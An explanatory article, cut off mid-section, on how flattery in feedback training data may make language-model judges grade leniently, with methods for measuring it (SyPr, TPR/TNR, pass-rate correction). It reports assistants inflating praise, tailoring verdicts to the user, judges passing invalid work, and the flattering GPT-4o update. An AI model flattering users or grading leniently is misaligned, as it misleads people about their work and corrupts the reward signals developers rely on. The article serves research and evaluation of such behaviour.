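# Flattery in feedback training data and lenient evaluation by language-model judges

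## How one model comes to give feedback, grade work and supply reward

AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and people often ask them for opinions on their own work, such as an essay, a program or a business plan. Developers also use these models as graders. A model can mark exam answers, check code that another model wrote, or rate thousands of candidate responses to steer further training. An author can discount a gushing comment, but inflated grades are harder to catch because often nobody reads them individually.

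Suppose a student asks a chat assistant for its opinion of a mediocre essay. The assistant calls the essay excellent and suggests a stronger last paragraph. Some weeks later, the developer has the same model score a batch of essays from 1 to 10 and uses the scores in a training run. The batch includes the student's essay, which deserves about a 5, but the student is not there to read the response. Is the model more likely to give the essay an 8 because it learned to overpraise in chat?

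A model that learns to flatter people in feedback may also grade leniently, because the same network does both jobs and training for one can alter the other. But it might keep the two separate, as many teachers do when they are gentle in conversation and strict when marking exams.

### How praise gets into a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues text plausibly. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the weights until the model imitates example responses to a set of prompts. Some of these examples, the feedback data, show an assistant commenting on work that a user has submitted. If the comments contain inflated praise, meaning more praise than the work deserves, the model learns to imitate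 it as readily as it does sound advice.

Preference training comes next. Someone compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the standard procedure, summarised in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the developer trains a preference model to predict these choices and score any response. Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the score as a reward to train the assistant towards higher-scoring responses. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the preference model and adjust the assistant's weights using the comparisons directly. If the people comparing responses like flattery, preference training will teach it even when the SFT examples contained none.

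### The model as judge

A model judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves outputs. A judge is lenient if it tends to score work higher than a trusted reference (such as a panel of experts) does, or to accept work that the reference rejects. Leniency takes different forms depending on what the judge has to produce.

Some judges give a single score. The prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) starts from zero and adds up to five points, with the fourth going to a response that is direct, comprehensive and well organised, even if it has slight room for improvement. The grading prompt in *EvoRS* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended tasks, is much stricter. It calls for a "severe but fair" grader, usually caps generic responses at 0.65 out of 1, and requires concrete evidence for anything above 0.72. A competent but unremarkable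 answer could plausibly get four points out of five under the older prompt and only 0.65 under the newer one. The wording of the instructions can therefore raise or lower scores without any change to the weights.

Other judges only accept or reject work, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good work that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad work that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero, so TPR alone does not measure leniency.

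In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) posed this as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B), and used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters as the label. Pairwise judging hides leniency, because overrating both responses by the same amount doesn't change which one the judge picks. The judge can still choose wrongly if it overrates one kind of response more than another.

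### From AI feedback to self-reward

AI feedback means scores or preferences from a model, used in place of human ones to train a model. The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. An existing assistant answered prompts that people had designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its own answers against a written principle, and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. That model then produced pairs of responses, and a feedback model chose the less harmful response in each pair. The researchers trained a preference model on these 182,831 comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the preference model supplied the reward.

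The feedback model in that work was typically a pretrained model with no assistant training, so it had not learned to please users. When the researchers wanted written reasoning before each choice, however, they used their helpful assistant as the judge. It reasoned better in writing, but it also retained whatever it had learned from training on human preferences.

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, merged the roles completely. Their model wrote responses, graded them and learned from the grades. Put a general-purpose assistant through the same loop and one set of weights ends up giving feedback, grading work and supplying reward:

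1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on example responses. For a general assistant these include comments on users' essays, code and plans. (Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples of grading.)
2. The model writes several responses to each new prompt. Yuan and colleagues sampled four.
3. The same weights receive a grading prompt and score each response. No user appears at this step.
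4. The scores become the training signal. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, threw out ties, and trained on the pairs with DPO; other developers feed scores directly into RL.
5. The updated weights take over as writer and as grader, and the loop returns to step 2. Users who ask the finished model about their essays get its feedback from these weights as well.

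Step 3 is also a case of self-review, a model's assessment of output that it produced itself.

In the original experiment, the human data ranked responses but didn't score them out of five, so Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write the example gradings and kept those whose order agreed with the human order. That filter checks whether better responses get higher scores, but not whether the scores are too high overall, so a lenient grader that gave most responses an extra point could have passed. The researchers did notice that many samples received a 4, and discarded some of them to keep the scores from clustering.

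They also used one model for both jobs because they expected "task transfer" between answering and judging. Their results give this some support. The later rounds trained the model on preferred and rejected responses, and as its answers improved, its rankings also came to match human ones more closely. But adding grading examples to the initial fine-tuning barely changed the quality of the answers (30.5% wins against 30.9% in head-to-head comparisons). The experiment didn't test whether generosity would transfer between the jobs in the same way.

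Later work extended the loop. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also compares its own judgments to train itself as a judge. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model scores its own responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, at every training step. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, cautions that it can be hard to ensure accurate rewards when the same model generates the responses and rewards them.

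Some commercial developers now use versions of this approach. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI taught its model to judge during SFT, then had it compare pairs of its own outputs to provide reward for creative writing and open-ended questions. Moonshot kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so its standards were based partly on something other than its own judgment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines the roles more fully. For tasks that are hard to verify, "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", or generative reward model, and RL trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek presents this as a strength because the model's reasoning then informs its scores, but a habit of overpraise, if the model had one, could affect them in the same way. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces synthetic data, including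 rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train future versions.

Outsiders can't tell how common it is for a single model to give feedback, grade work and supply reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or data pipelines, but notes that the documentation is often partial.

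### Warmth, bending and leniency

People use "flattery" for several things that come apart once a grader is involved. Write *q(w)* for the score that a trusted reference gives a work *w*, *s(w)* for the model's score when it knows nothing about any user, and *s(w, u)* for its score after a user has said *u*, for instance "I wrote this". Then:

- leniency is a positive average of *s(w) − q(w)* over a set of works;
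- feedback sycophancy is a difference between *s(w, u)* and *s(w)*, with the work unchanged.

Neither expression includes tone. A model can be both warm and accurate when it tells the student that the topic was well chosen, that the second paragraph nearly works, and that the essay deserves a 5. Anthropic likewise asks for tact without white lies or "empty validation" in *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Models can also express warmth when nobody has submitted work to assess. When Bai and colleagues trained some of their models for too long, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to hostile prompts.

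Sharma and colleagues tested whether assistants change their feedback to suit the user. They asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first neutrally and then with an added line such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the new comment was more positive than the neutral one. Comments were often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. A model that adjusts its feedback this way can therefore be too harsh as well as too kind. The test does not detect general leniency, because it compares each comment with the same assistant's neutral comment. A model that called every essay excellent, whatever the user said about it, would show no change.

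Some leniency comes from where a developer sets the cut-off for accepting an answer, and has nothing to do with flattery. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, had language models judge short factual answers by estimating the probability that each was correct. With the cut-off at 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the answers from two untrained models, many of them wrong, even though it had no author to please. Raising the cut-off until the judge accepted only 35% of answers made it too strict, although its weights had not changed. It then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer to which it had given a probability of 0.96.

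A model trained on overgenerous comments could learn a friendly manner, a rule of raising the verdict when an author is present, or a general habit of overrating work. Only the general habit would raise scores in a grading run with no author.

### The claims to test

Flattery in the training data corrupts a reward signal only if five conditions hold. The feedback data must contain enough inflated praise to affect training. The model must learn to overpraise from it, rather than learning only the useful advice that surrounds the praise. Training on feedback to users must also make the model grade more leniently when there is no user to please. The model must be lenient toward its own output too. Finally, the inflated scores must distort the reward, which doesn't happen if every score is inflated by the same amount and training uses only the differences between scores.

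The causal account depends on transfer, the claim that training a model to give inflated praise also makes it grade more leniently. Anthropic gives one reason to take the claim seriously when it writes in its constitution that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. This is a developer's stated understanding, illustrated with a hypothetical example, and not a measurement of grades. To test transfer properly, researchers can train otherwise identical models on inflated and on accurate feedback and compare how they grade. They can also use steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait without retraining, and measure whether the grades change.

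The later claims can be true for other reasons. A model may favour its own essays because they are written in the style it rates highly, and a judge may accept too much because someone set its passing threshold too low. Someone deciding whether to trust a grader can measure its leniency without knowing the cause, but someone trying to fix it needs to know the cause, because removing inflated praise from the feedback data will do little for a judge whose only fault is a low threshold.

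## Finding inflated praise in feedback data and in a model's comments

Feedback sycophancy and praise that is too high for everyone need separate tests. Both tests work on a model's comments, and the one for general overpraise can also score comments already in a training set.

### Changing the cue and keeping the work

Sharma and colleagues' feedback test is easy to repeat on any set of works. A tester uses a neutral prompt to ask the model for a comment on each work, then asks again in a new conversation with one sentence added: the user really likes the work, really dislikes it, wrote it, or did not write it. A judge counts how often the second comment is more positive.

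If the added sentence makes no difference, the new comment should be the more positive one about half the time. The cues come in opposing pairs, so a tester can also check that "I like this" and "I dislike this" push the comments in opposite directions. Longer prompts alone would not have that effect. The authorship cues matter separately because people often submit their own work without saying what they think of it.

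The original experiment tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, and all five tailored their feedback to the user. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is better evidence that the test works than of how current assistants behave. Anyone can rerun the test on a current model in an afternoon.

The test still misses praise that is equally inflated for everyone, because inflation that appears in both *s(w, u)* and *s(w)* cancels out. An assistant with that fault may be more worrying as a grader, since it inflates praise whether or not a user is present.

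The neutral prompt may not be very neutral either. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks for comments probably wrote it, and a model could learn to assume so.

### Comparing praise given with praise warranted

Finding praise that is too high for everyone requires a standard for how much praise a work deserves. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called SyPr, which calculates how far the praise in a model's response exceeds what is warranted, given the user's expected ability and what they contributed.

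**Observed praise.** A language model reads the response sentence by sentence. It labels each sentence as praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought this through carefully"), of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"), or as no praise at all. It also rates the intensity of each piece of praise, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. "That's correct" counts as very weak praise. Reassurance such as "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't count. For each target *t* (person, process or outcome), observed praise is the sum of the intensities *m* of the sentences that praise it:

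*P(t) = Σ m*

**Warranted praise.** Let *V* be the quality of the contribution and *E* the score that one would expect from this user, both between 0 and 1. Warranted praise depends on the gap between them:

*W(t) = α · σ(β₀ + β₁ · (V − E))*

Here *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Warranted praise therefore rises as people exceed expectations, but never above *α*. In the full model, each target can have its own *α*, *β₀* and *β₁*.

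**Excess praise.** The measure subtracts one from the other and ignores any shortfall, so a response that is too cold scores zero:

*X(t) = max(0, P(t) − W(t))*

**The final score.** A weighted sum over the three targets gives

*SyPr = Σ λ(t) · X(t)*

To set the parameters, two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as appropriate or excessive. They then fitted the formula to part of that set, aiming to put acceptable responses near 0 and excessive ones above 0.05. The fitted curve is the same for all three targets, with *α* = 3.2154, *β₀* = −1.3351 and *β₁* = 4.2306.

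Take an invented case. A graduate student submits an essay of quality 0.4, where one would expect 0.7 from such a student. The assistant calls it "an excellent essay" (intensity 0.6, also invented) and "a really original argument" (0.5). Both sentences praise the outcome, so *P* = 1.1. The gap *V − E* is −0.3, and the fitted curve gives

*W = 3.2154 × σ(−1.3351 − 1.2692) = 3.2154 × 0.069 ≈ 0.22*

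The excess is 1.1 − 0.22 = 0.88. With an invented weight of 0.3 for outcome praise, the score is about 0.26, well above 0.05. The fitted weights run from about 0.15 to 0.33, and any of them would give the same verdict.

If the same essay came from a beginner, who would be expected to reach only 0.1, the gap would be +0.3 and warranted praise would rise to about 1.55. The same two sentences of praise would no longer exceed that level, so the score would be zero.

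Adjusting praise for a person's expected score makes sense when deciding how to talk to them. It makes less sense for grading, because a grader should give equally good essays the same mark, whether a beginner or a graduate wrote them. Under the fitted curve, a wrong answer from a five-year-old expected to score 0.05 warrants about 0.56 units of praise, and a right answer from a mathematics professor expected to score 0.99 warrants about 0.69. A training set full of comments like these could pass the SyPr test and still teach a model to praise weak work. To check for leniency, an auditor should hold *E* constant across all examples and refit the curve, so that warranted praise depends only on the work.

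The formula also sets a separate allowance for each target. The assistant in the example could give mild praise to the student, the student's effort and the essay, with an allowance of 0.22 for each, but the same total praise for the essay alone would count as excessive.

### How well the measure agrees with people

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared SyPr with human labels they had not used in fitting it. They report AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen excessive response above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. SyPr scored 0.919, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.700 when given the whole conversation and a written five-point rubric for sycophantic praise.

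So a developer who just asks a strong model whether a comment is flattering will get a much worse answer. Even adding up the praise without considering whether it was deserved did better than the rubric, at 0.851. Accounting for the quality of the contribution raised this only to 0.863, and most of the remaining gain came from the user's expected ability. This is unsurprising, since the labels were judgments about what was appropriate to say to a particular person, but it means the headline figure overstates how well SyPr would detect praise that is too high for the work alone.

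The people who labelled the responses had also designed the measure. As a check, Vennemeyer and colleagues recruited two American school educators, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, and gave them a definition of praise but no training in the framework. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when two people always agree, was 0.742 between the researchers, 0.581 between the educators, and 0.454 on average between the educators and the researchers. Against the educators' labels, SyPr's AUROC fell to 0.843, while the GPT-5.4 judge's stayed at 0.699.

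Experienced teachers recognise flattery in feedback but disagree about where it begins. I would trust SyPr more to rank models or datasets than to establish that exactly 15% of a model's comments are flattery.

### Which comments overpraise

The researchers generated responses to 13,200 combinations of user, contribution and prompt. The contributions were answers to school mathematics, chemistry and economics questions, pieces of moral reasoning, and empty statements that the user presented as profound. SyPr flagged excess praise in 32.3% of responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Far more responses contained praise of some kind, from 68.4% for GPT-5.4 to 88.2% for DeepSeek.

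The subject made more difference than the model. On moral reasoning SyPr flagged 67.7% of DeepSeek's responses, 53.9% of GPT-5.4's and 41.9% of Claude's, while on chemistry and economics Claude's rates were 0.3% and 1.3%. The human labels, which cover a smaller sample of two models, follow the same pattern:

| Type of contribution | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics answers | 0.0% | 3.8% |
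| Chemistry answers | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| School mathematics answers | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| "Profound" statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| All | 17.0% | 18.6% |

None of these tasks is quite like reviewing a user's essay, program or business plan. Moral reasoning comes closest to an essay, since the user offers an extended argument that has no answer key. Developers most want a model judge for this kind of work because they can't check it automatically.

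Most of the excess praise was for the user's answer or argument, with less for the user's character or effort. Models often called ordinary contributions insightful or nuanced. Their praise also increased only weakly with the amount warranted. Across ten groups of GPT-5.4 responses sorted by warranted praise, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. A grader with the same tendency would give scores that were too high and too close together, though these models were commenting to users and weren't asked for grades.

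The models gave excess praise more often when the user's message ended with "What do you think?" Qwen3's rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%, and GPT-5.4's from 7.1% to 15.2%. GPT-5.4's two rates average about 11%, which doesn't fit its reported overall rate of 15.1%.

### Auditing the training data

Vennemeyer and colleagues scored new responses, but the same calculation works on stored ones. An auditor can select the SFT examples in which users submit work, get trusted quality scores for a sample of the submissions (from experts, or from tests for code), and measure the praise in each comment. If comments on the worst work contain about as much praise as comments on the best, a model that imitates them will learn to praise work largely regardless of its quality.

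For preference data, the auditor should instead compare the praise in the preferred and rejected responses to the same work, because preference training trains the model on the difference between them. If both responses overpraise equally, the pair doesn't train the model to overpraise more.

The cue-varying test is less useful on stored data, which rarely contains the same work with two different remarks from the user. It is more useful once there is a model to query, and a developer who saved a copy of the model after each training stage can run the test on every copy.

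### Where in training sycophancy appears

The training stage where the problem arises determines which data to clean. Many researchers have blamed preference training, arguing that people reward assistants for agreeing with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that view on three small open model families, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each main stage.

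They ran three benchmarks on the checkpoints. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A set of opinion questions, from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, counts how often the model sides with the view that the user has just expressed, with 50% as the neutral point. ELEPHANT looks at personal advice and counts responses that emotionally validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

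| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
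| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT account for most of the score.

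The 92% figure overstates the case because it attributes to SFT what the pretrained model already did. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest rise on the same questions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Neither human preferences nor SFT examples directly explain that rise.

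A bigger problem is that none of the three benchmarks measures feedback on work. SFT may well teach models to overpraise essays, but the sharp rise in ELEPHANT scores at SFT is weak evidence for it. When Vennemeyer and colleagues checked how well ELEPHANT's measures identify excessive praise, emotional validation did no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), even though it sounds a lot like praise. The measure of avoiding direct guidance did better, at 0.732.

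### Scoring the datasets themselves

Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to particular training sets. They gave each model 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion, and recorded the model's activations on the answer that agrees with the user and on the one that doesn't. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a direction, then ran samples of the training data through the model and measured how far each example's activations lay along that direction.

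They checked the direction by steering the models with it on 20 prompts. Five of these asked for praise of weak work, such as a wedding toast that compared marriage to a dishwasher, which the user was proud of. A judge scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering towards sycophancy raised the average score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3 at the layer used to score its data. Steering away from sycophancy lowered OLMo 3's score by 11 points.

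On average, SFT examples scored higher than preference examples in Tülu 3, lower in OLMo 3, and about the same in SmolLM3. But the models were trained on more SFT examples, from 7 times as many in Tülu 3 to 43 times as many in SmolLM3, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

These scores do not show that feedback data contains inflated praise. SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset teaches summarising, and OLMo 3's consists of school mathematics problems about invented people. Flattery would be unexpected in either. Yang and colleagues notice that the high-scoring examples often contain named individuals and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may be picking up a pleasant tone as much as any willingness to flatter. The direction was also derived from agreement with opinions, which earlier research cited by Vennemeyer and colleagues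 found to be separable from praise inside models.

Counting examples is a doubtful way to compare the stages, because there is no reason to expect one SFT example and one preference pair to have equal effects. Yang and colleagues also report that preferred responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction than rejected ones in all three families, which fits poorly with their paper's title.

They also acknowledge that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had already gone through preference training, so human preferences could have indirectly shaped the flattery attributed to SFT.

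### Whether preferences and optimisation reward flattery

The older case against preference training starts with Sharma and colleagues, who found in human comparisons of responses that people were somewhat more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, other things being equal. When they optimised responses against a preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, which they took as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contribute too. The two sides of this dispute are closer than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests.

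In a larger study of preference data, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model judge rate each response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries.

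Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so the researchers split the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. One category, claims about the user's own actions and outputs, is close to feedback on work. When these claims were valid, the gap in favour of agreeable responses was 15.1 points in HH-RLHF, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. When nobody could verify them, the gap was 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5 points, respectively.

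Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by preferring agreement. But they point out that data can favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing is rewarded. The same could happen with feedback. If users mostly submit good work and people rightly prefer the warmer comment, a model trained on those comparisons could learn to be warm without learning when to stop.

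In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy inside reward models and subtracted its output from the reward. Optimising several open models against the corrected reward made them less sycophantic. They argue that reward models learned from human preferences often reward sycophancy. The reduction alone doesn't show this, because a penalty can also suppress a habit that the original reward never encouraged.

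The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they showed it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

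The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update. A cue-varying test on a few hundred essays might have given those testers numerical evidence for their concern.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward. Its account is still good evidence that a change in reward can make an assistant much more flattering, whatever the assistant had learned from SFT. The account is compatible with the scores from Yang and colleagues, whose three model families were never trained with a reward built from the ratings of millions of chat users.

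It remains unknown which training stage causes models to inflate praise when they comment on people's work. The OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could find out for those models. They could ask each checkpoint to comment on the same essays and programs, with and without a cue, and compare its praise with trusted scores. Until then, a developer who cleans only the SFT comments, or only the preference pairs, does not know whether that data caused the inflated praise.

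## Measuring whether a judge is too lenient

Overpraise in a model's comments is only weak evidence that it grades too generously. To check, a tester has to give the model work of known quality, ask for a grade with no user present, and compare that grade with the one the work deserves.

### Setting up the test

1. Collect works with labels from a source more reliable than the judge, such as subject experts, or test suites for code. Include plenty of bad work, some of it with faults that are hard to spot.
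2. Remove anything that shows who made each work or what that person thinks of it. This includes the name of any model that wrote it, since models may favour their own output.
3. Give the judge each work in a new conversation, with the grading prompt and scale that it will have in real use.
4. Keep every verdict, including those that the software could not read.
5. Report mean signed error, TPR, TNR and rank agreement separately.

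Mean signed error is the average gap between the judge's score and the reference score, positive for a lenient judge and negative for a harsh one. A tester can also calculate a scoring judge's TPR and TNR by choosing a pass mark. Rank agreement, usually a correlation, measures whether better works get higher scores.

A judge can agree reasonably well with humans on ranking while its scores are far too high or too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on the official scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on the same essays, which could easily decide whether a student passes.

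The TNR is calculated only from the bad works, so a tester needs many of them. With 50 bad works and a true TNR of 0.25, the estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With 300, the margin falls to about 5. If bad work is rare, it makes sense to seek it out instead of sampling at random. This doesn't distort either rate, because the TPR uses only good works and the TNR only bad ones.

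The way grading software handles unreadable verdicts can affect the results. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a debate between judges in which the software recorded a vote for option A whenever it failed to read a first-round answer. They had not logged how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the result came from the debate. Similarly, a grading system that recorded unreadable verdicts as passes would look lenient whatever model it used.

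The results apply only to the model version and prompt that the tester used. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Rewording the rubric barely changed the ranking of the judges by leniency in Portuguese, but changed it considerably on a set of English essays.

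### Why overall accuracy hides leniency

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges accepted far too much feedback as valid. They gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students and asked for feedback to help each student fix the code. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

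Most judges had a TPR of at least 96%, but their TNR was typically below 25%, which means they let through more than three-quarters of the bad advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, at 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, at 83.8%.

Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge could reach high accuracy without catching much of it. The table shows the accuracy that each pair of rates implies, first with the original mix of feedback and then with a mix in which only 40% is valid:

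| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy, 92.5% valid | Accuracy, 40% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 40.0% |
| Typical lenient judge | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 65.6% |

On the original mix, the judge that accepts everything has the highest accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest. The order reverses when most of the feedback is bad. A developer who picks a judge by its accuracy on mostly good work may therefore pick one that accepts nearly everything.

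The judges usually overestimated how much feedback was valid, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge accepted only 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, while the experts had found 92.8% of it valid. About 9.7% of verdicts were missing or did not match the feedback they were meant to assess.

Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias", but their experiment does not show that the judges were trying to agree with anyone. To reject bad feedback, a judge has to work out what the student intended, what the code actually does, and whether the suggested fix would help. A model that cannot do this may accept the feedback simply because it sees nothing wrong. The study covers one task and models from 2025 or earlier, so current judges need their own test. (Jain and colleagues also tried ways of combining and correcting the judges.)

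### Correcting the pass rate

If a tester knows a judge's TPR and TNR, they can estimate how much of a batch is really good from the share that the judge passes. Suppose that 40% of the works are good, and that the judge has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25. It passes 96% of the good works and 75% of the bad ones:

*0.40 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.834*

The judge therefore passes 83.4% of a batch in which only 40% deserves to pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

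*true share = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)*

In this example the correction recovers the right answer:

*(0.834 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.084 / 0.21 = 0.40*

The small denominator makes the corrected share sensitive to errors. This judge would pass 75% of a batch with no good work and 96% of a batch with no bad work. Because only 21 points separate these two rates, an error of one point in the measured pass rate shifts the corrected share by almost five points. Errors in the TNR also have a large effect. An estimate of 0.30 would give a corrected share of 52%, and an estimate of 0.20 would give 21%.

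When TPR and TNR add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad work equally often, and the formula divides by zero. No correction can help, because the verdicts contain no information about quality. The result becomes less stable as the sum approaches 1.

Lee and colleagues also give an approximate variance for the corrected share. Write *θ* for that share, *p* for the observed rate over *n* works, and *m₁* and *m₀* for the numbers of good and bad works that people have labelled to estimate the two rates. Then:

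*Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²*

With a very large batch, the first term almost disappears, and the rest depends on the labelled works. If people label 100 good and 100 bad works for the judge in the example, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 4,000 labelled works, roughly three-quarters of them bad. A tester could get the same precision by ignoring the judge and labelling about 370 works chosen at random from the batch. If the judge's TPR and TNR were both 0.9, about 220 labelled works would be enough. So the correction works best on judges that are already fairly good. With a very lenient judge, it is worthwhile only if the same labels can be reused for many batches.

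Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten good works and ten bad, and using the results to decide which kind to label more of. For lenient judges, this usually means labelling more bad works.

The correction still works if the share of good work changes between batches, but it assumes that the two rates stay the same, and they may not. A judge can have a high TNR on a batch of obvious nonsense and a low one on a batch of plausible mistakes. If the judge in the example passed only 70% of a new batch, the formula would give a true share of −24%, and the tester would know that the old rates no longer applied.

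### High scores without supporting evidence

Some judges almost never give low scores. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had six small vision-language models score how well computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. Each model scored about 174,000 portraits from 0 to 100 and explained its scores.

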